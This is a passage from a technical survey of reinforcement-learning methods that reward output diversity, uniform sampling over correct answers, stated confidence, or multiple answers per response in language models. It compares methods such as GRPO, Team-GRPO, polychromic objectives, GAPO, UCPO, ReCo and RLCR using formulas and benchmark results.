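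Training with the combined reward instead of accuracy alone reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence by 34.5% on the training questions with new respondents and by 14.6% on new questions. Accuracy stayed about the same. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they match exactly.

Supervised training on the answer distributions reached a much lower divergence on the training questions than the combined reward did (0.0075 compared with 0.0679), but the model mostly gave every demographic group the same distribution of answers. The correlation between its group differences and the real ones was only 0.077, compared with 0.329 for the combined reward. Giving every group the overall distribution for each question gave a divergence of 0.0071, lower than either trained model. A model can therefore match the overall variety of answers almost perfectly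 while missing most of the differences between groups.

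## Diversity bonuses, uniform targets and several answers at once

A scoring rule compares samples with an observed outcome or a known distribution, but often neither exists. For example, nobody can say how often a model should use each valid proof of a theorem, or how often it should name each city when asked for a city. Developers who want variety in such cases can reward it directly, aim for equal probability among acceptable answers, or train the model to write several answers in one response. Each method still favours some distribution, even if the developer never specifies one.

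### A bonus for being different

The simplest bonus adds λ times the share of the other rollouts that gave a different answer to each rollout's quality score f. Gao and colleagues show that if training credits this bonus correctly, the best policy gives answer y the probability

(f(y) − ν) / (2λ)

or zero if that is negative, where ν is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If four answers have qualities 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and λ is 1, the best probabilities are about 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%. These values come from the quality scale and λ, not from evidence about how often each answer is right. If one answer is correct, with quality 1, and the rest are wrong, with quality 0, the formula implies that any λ above 1/2 makes it worthwhile to give wrong answers on purpose.

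Group centring weakens the bonus. For the same four answers, GRPO with four rollouts favours giving the best answer 87.5% of the time, the second-best 12.5% of the time, and the other two never. With two rollouts, the bonus has no effect and GRPO favours always giving the best answer. Tripling λ fixes the problem with four rollouts, but no value of λ fixes it with two.

Retuning λ also fails when the bonus multiplies quality, as it does in DARLING, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Gao and colleagues studied a reward of this kind, q(1 + λD), where q is quality and D is the average distance in meaning to the other rollouts. With two rollouts at distance d, GRPO gives the first an advantage of

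½ (q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd)

The distance only magnifies the difference in quality, so two equally good answers get zero whether they are identical or completely different. Raising λ from 0.25 to 2 lowered the average distance between rollouts late in training from 0.193 to 0.147.

They then tested a 9-billion-parameter model on NoveltyBench, which draws ten answers to each open-ended prompt, counts the distinct ones and calculates a utility from the quality of each new answer:

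| Training | Distinct answers | Utility of the set | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 rollouts | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 rollouts | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO, which credits the bonus correctly, mostly preserved the variety that the untrained model already had. The model trained with GRPO collapsed, but its first answers were better, so someone who reads only one answer should prefer it.

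### Sets that are both successful and varied

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, reward a whole set of attempts with the product

(average reward) × (share of attempts that are distinct)

The second factor counts as zero if all the attempts are the same. Suppose an agent makes four attempts to reach a goal. If all four succeed by the same route, the set scores 1 × 0 = 0. If all four succeed by two different routes, it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If two succeed and two fail, but all four differ, it also scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

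For training, Hamid and colleagues run eight attempts from the same starting point and form sets of four. Every attempt in a set gets the set's score minus the average score of the sets. Because the sets differ, this subtraction doesn't cancel the whole signal. An unusual attempt that fails can still get a positive advantage if the others in its set succeed. This is intentional, because unusual attempts may lead to new solutions.

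But the objective can also reward failure that leads nowhere. Suppose one action always works, another never does, and the policy picks the first with probability a. The expected score of four attempts is then

(a − a⁴)/2

This is highest at a = 0.63, so the best-scoring policy fails 37% of the time even though it could always succeed. With an unlimited supply of different failures, the best success rate falls to about 55%. (These calculations are not from the paper.)

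The experiments used conditions more favorable to the method. In grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions, two attempts counted as distinct if they visited different sets of rooms, so varied attempts could all succeed. Training also applied the polychromic objective only at selected points and used ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, everywhere else. On the Goto task, single-attempt success was 34% before training, 46% with PPO and 80% with the polychromic objective. On Bosslevel, which has more complex instructions, the figures were 21%, 39% and 45%.

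Coverage, the share of grid layouts that the agent solves at least once in k attempts, also improved. The polychromic version matched or beat the pretrained policy at almost every k, while PPO fell below it with many attempts. The polychromic version's coverage kept rising until about 80 attempts, compared with about 20 for the other methods. In a separate task, listing triangles in a graph, the polychromic version found more distinct valid triangles than PPO, but a slightly smaller share of its outputs were valid. These tests support the method for finding more solutions, but they used small models in artificial environments.

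### Equal probability for every valid answer

Sometimes a uniform distribution is exactly what the user asked for. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, trained models to pick an item at random from a list. Their method, GAPO, gives a valid answer the reward

1 − (f − 1/L)

where L is the length of the list and f is the answer's share of the valid rollouts. An invalid answer gets −1. Suppose eight rollouts on a four-item list split 5, 2, 1 and 0. The three items that appear earn 0.625, 1 and 1.125 per rollout, and centring turns these into −0.16, +0.22 and +0.34. The missing item gets no direct push and gains only as the most common one declines.

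The target 1/L is the same for every valid answer, so it affects only the gap between valid and invalid answers. The method favours a uniform distribution because it penalizes repetition and treats all valid answers alike.

The share f includes the rollout itself, which generally adds a push towards fewer outcomes. Anschel and colleagues argue that the update is still unbiased because the reward formula does not contain the model's parameters. Gao and colleagues show that this condition isn't enough, because group centring also adds a bias. With a uniform target and more than two rollouts in the group, both errors weaken the push towards variety but, by symmetry, don't move the optimum. With two valid rollouts, the rewards are always equal, so the model learns nothing about variety.

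When the trained models chose from lists on topics not covered in training, their choices had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence from uniform below 0.1, compared with more than 0.3 for models without this training. The training also made answers more varied when the prompt had no list. A 32-billion-parameter model asked 500 times for an item in a category, such as a city, gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24.

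On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under flexible matching, so the model's formatting may have changed more than its mathematical ability. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 65.6%.

### Equal probability for every correct solution

Lochab and colleagues apply the uniform target to reasoning problems, where chance determines which correct solution dominates when training rewards correctness. In a simulation with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and all equally likely at first, GRPO collapsed onto a single correct output in all five runs, and which one it was varied between runs.

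Lochab and colleagues argue for equal probabilities because they make a model more robust. Suppose a model can use four correct methods and one later stops working. If an adversary picks which one, a uniform policy still succeeds 75% of the time, while a policy that has collapsed to a single method always fails. But if the method that fails is chosen at random, every way of dividing the probability among the four gives the same 75% average success for a single attempt. Variety then helps only with repeated attempts. With two attempts, the uniform policy succeeds 94% of the time and the collapsed one still succeeds 75%.

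A second argument, that the uniform policy is also the exact optimum when training maximizes correctness plus a small entropy bonus, is only approximately true. The optimum gives each output a probability proportional to exp(R/w), where R is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the weight of the bonus. Wrong outputs therefore keep some probability. In the 20-output simulation, together they would get 4% of it at w = 0.2 and 43% at w = 0.5. A language model has far more wrong outputs than correct ones, which makes a general entropy bonus riskier.

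Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) therefore applies the pressure only among correct outputs. It maximizes

log Z − τ KL(u‖q)

Z is the model's total probability of a correct output, q is how it divides that probability among correct outputs, and u is the uniform distribution over them. The second term is a penalty that is zero when q equals u. In practice, UCPO keeps the correct rollouts' total advantage the same but gives more of it to the less probable ones. If three correct rollouts have probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1 and τ is 0.2, the value used in training, UCPO multiplies their advantages by 0.89, 0.97 and 1.14.

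The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| General entropy bonus | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 |
| Entropy-based advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |
| Pass@k training | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 |
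| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO and noticeably reduced pass@1 only for the smallest model. Its lead over the next-best method at pass@64 was always less than one point. This lead is too small to show that the uniform target itself matters, especially since two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

"Uniform" also depends on what counts as one solution. Lochab and colleagues treat all responses that use the same strategy as one solution in their analysis, but UCPO's weights depend on the probability of each individual response. If one strategy had nine wordings and another had only one, making every response equally likely would give the first strategy 90% of the probability.

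*ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method with no stated target. It divides each rollout's weight by the number of times that rollout is expected to appear in the group. With exact probabilities, every correct response would get the same total push however common it is, which again favours a uniform distribution. But exact probabilities would give long responses enormous weights, so ReCo uses the typical probability per token, which makes the correction much weaker. ReCo also reduces updates to tokens the model already predicts with high confidence. With both changes, average pass@64 was higher than with GRPO for all three models tested. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO lowered average pass@64 from 59.7% to 46.2%, while ReCo lowered it only to 57.5%.

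### Writing the uncertainty down

A model can also state its uncertainty instead of showing it through varied samples. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduce RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence c. The reward is

1{correct} − (c − 1{correct})²

which is the usual reward for correctness minus a Brier score. If an answer is right with probability p, the best confidence is c = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

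This works even when the developer has only one response. The confidence is an explicit probability, so it has no sampling error to correct. The reward also depends only on the response, so subtracting the group mean does not change what the model learns on average.

But the samples should still collapse to one answer. Suppose A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that always answers A with 70% confidence has an expected reward of 0.49. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, giving the correct confidence each time, has an expected reward of 0.37. Someone who sampled the first model ten times and counted votes would conclude that A was certain.

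Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score could also let the model do better by being wrong on purpose. An answer that is right half the time would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scores, suitably scaled, avoid this problem.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. Accuracy was about the same as with training for correctness alone (62.1% against 63.0%), but the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other datasets the calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, which is still large.

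When repeated sampling produced different answers to the same question, the model's confidences in them should have added up to at most one. Their sum was close to one on HotPotQA but often exceeded one on unfamiliar data, so the model was sometimes confident in several contradictory answers.

### Several answers in one response

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write K different answers in one response and rewards it for the number that are correct. If only one answer can be correct, the reward is 1 when the list contains it and 0 otherwise. The best policy then lists the K answers most likely to be right, and it can give the same list every time. In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and the average Brier score of those confidences is subtracted from the reward. Because the Brier score is applied to stated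 probabilities, the answers don't need to be independent of one another, as they would for a fair score for samples.

With K = 3 and an 8-billion-parameter model, Puri and colleagues compared one list of three answers with three separate samples from a model trained to give single answers. These are the results without confidences:

| Measure | Diagnosis, separate samples | Diagnosis, one list | Coding, separate samples | Coding, one list |
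|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per set | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.35 |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 50% | 42% | 29% | 49% |
| Tokens per set | 1,191 | 677 | 512 | 235 |

The lists contained more correct answers and used about half as many tokens. For diagnosis, the first answer on the list was less accurate than a single sample, so the method is less suitable for someone who will read only one answer. The answers can also differ only superficially. The coding test counts programs as different if their syntax differs, and in one published example, two of the three programs compare the lengths of the same two strings and differ only in their intermediate variables.

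Adding a confidence to each answer reduced the calibration error for the first answer from 0.16 to 0.01 on medical diagnosis. On HotPotQA the error fell only from 0.38 to 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to one, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The training format allowed a lower total, but this tendency persisted after reinforcement learning.

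### Whether to reward variety without evidence

A uniform target can pull a model far from the true distribution when one exists. If A is right 90% of the time and B 10%, a model that gives each answer half the time has an expected Brier score, summed over the two answers, that is 0.32 worse than the best possible. A model that always answers A is only 0.02 worse. With two answers, a uniform model is further from the truth than a collapsed one whenever the likelier answer is right more than 75% of the time. A proper scoring rule avoids this error because it rewards giving a less likely answer only as much probability as the outcomes support.

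Scoring rules are less useful for choosing among correct outputs. If most reference solutions use algebra and a few use geometry, a rule that compares whole solutions would teach the model to copy those proportions. The proportions reflect who wrote the references, not which method is better, so they may be no more justified than equal probabilities. A uniform target at least protects against the failure of any one method, and it requires only a correctness checker.

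The strongest case for a direct bonus is that it helps exploration. Li and colleagues report that rewarding diversity during training also improved response quality, which a scoring rule for the final distribution is not designed to do. But exploration requires variety while the model is learning, and the final model may not need it. One standard bonus shrinks each time the agent tries the same action, so its influence fades during training. Hamid and colleagues added this bonus to PPO and found that coverage with many attempts improved but stayed below the pretrained policy's. A temporary bonus can therefore help a model find solutions without ensuring that it keeps them.

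If a checker is available, the developer can limit the reward for variety to outputs that pass, as UCPO does. Without a checker, a bonus can reward wrong answers, so a scoring rule is safer if the true outcome eventually becomes known. A developer could also combine a scoring rule, which sets how often each final answer appears, with a uniformity term, which spreads that answer's probability over the different ways of reaching it.
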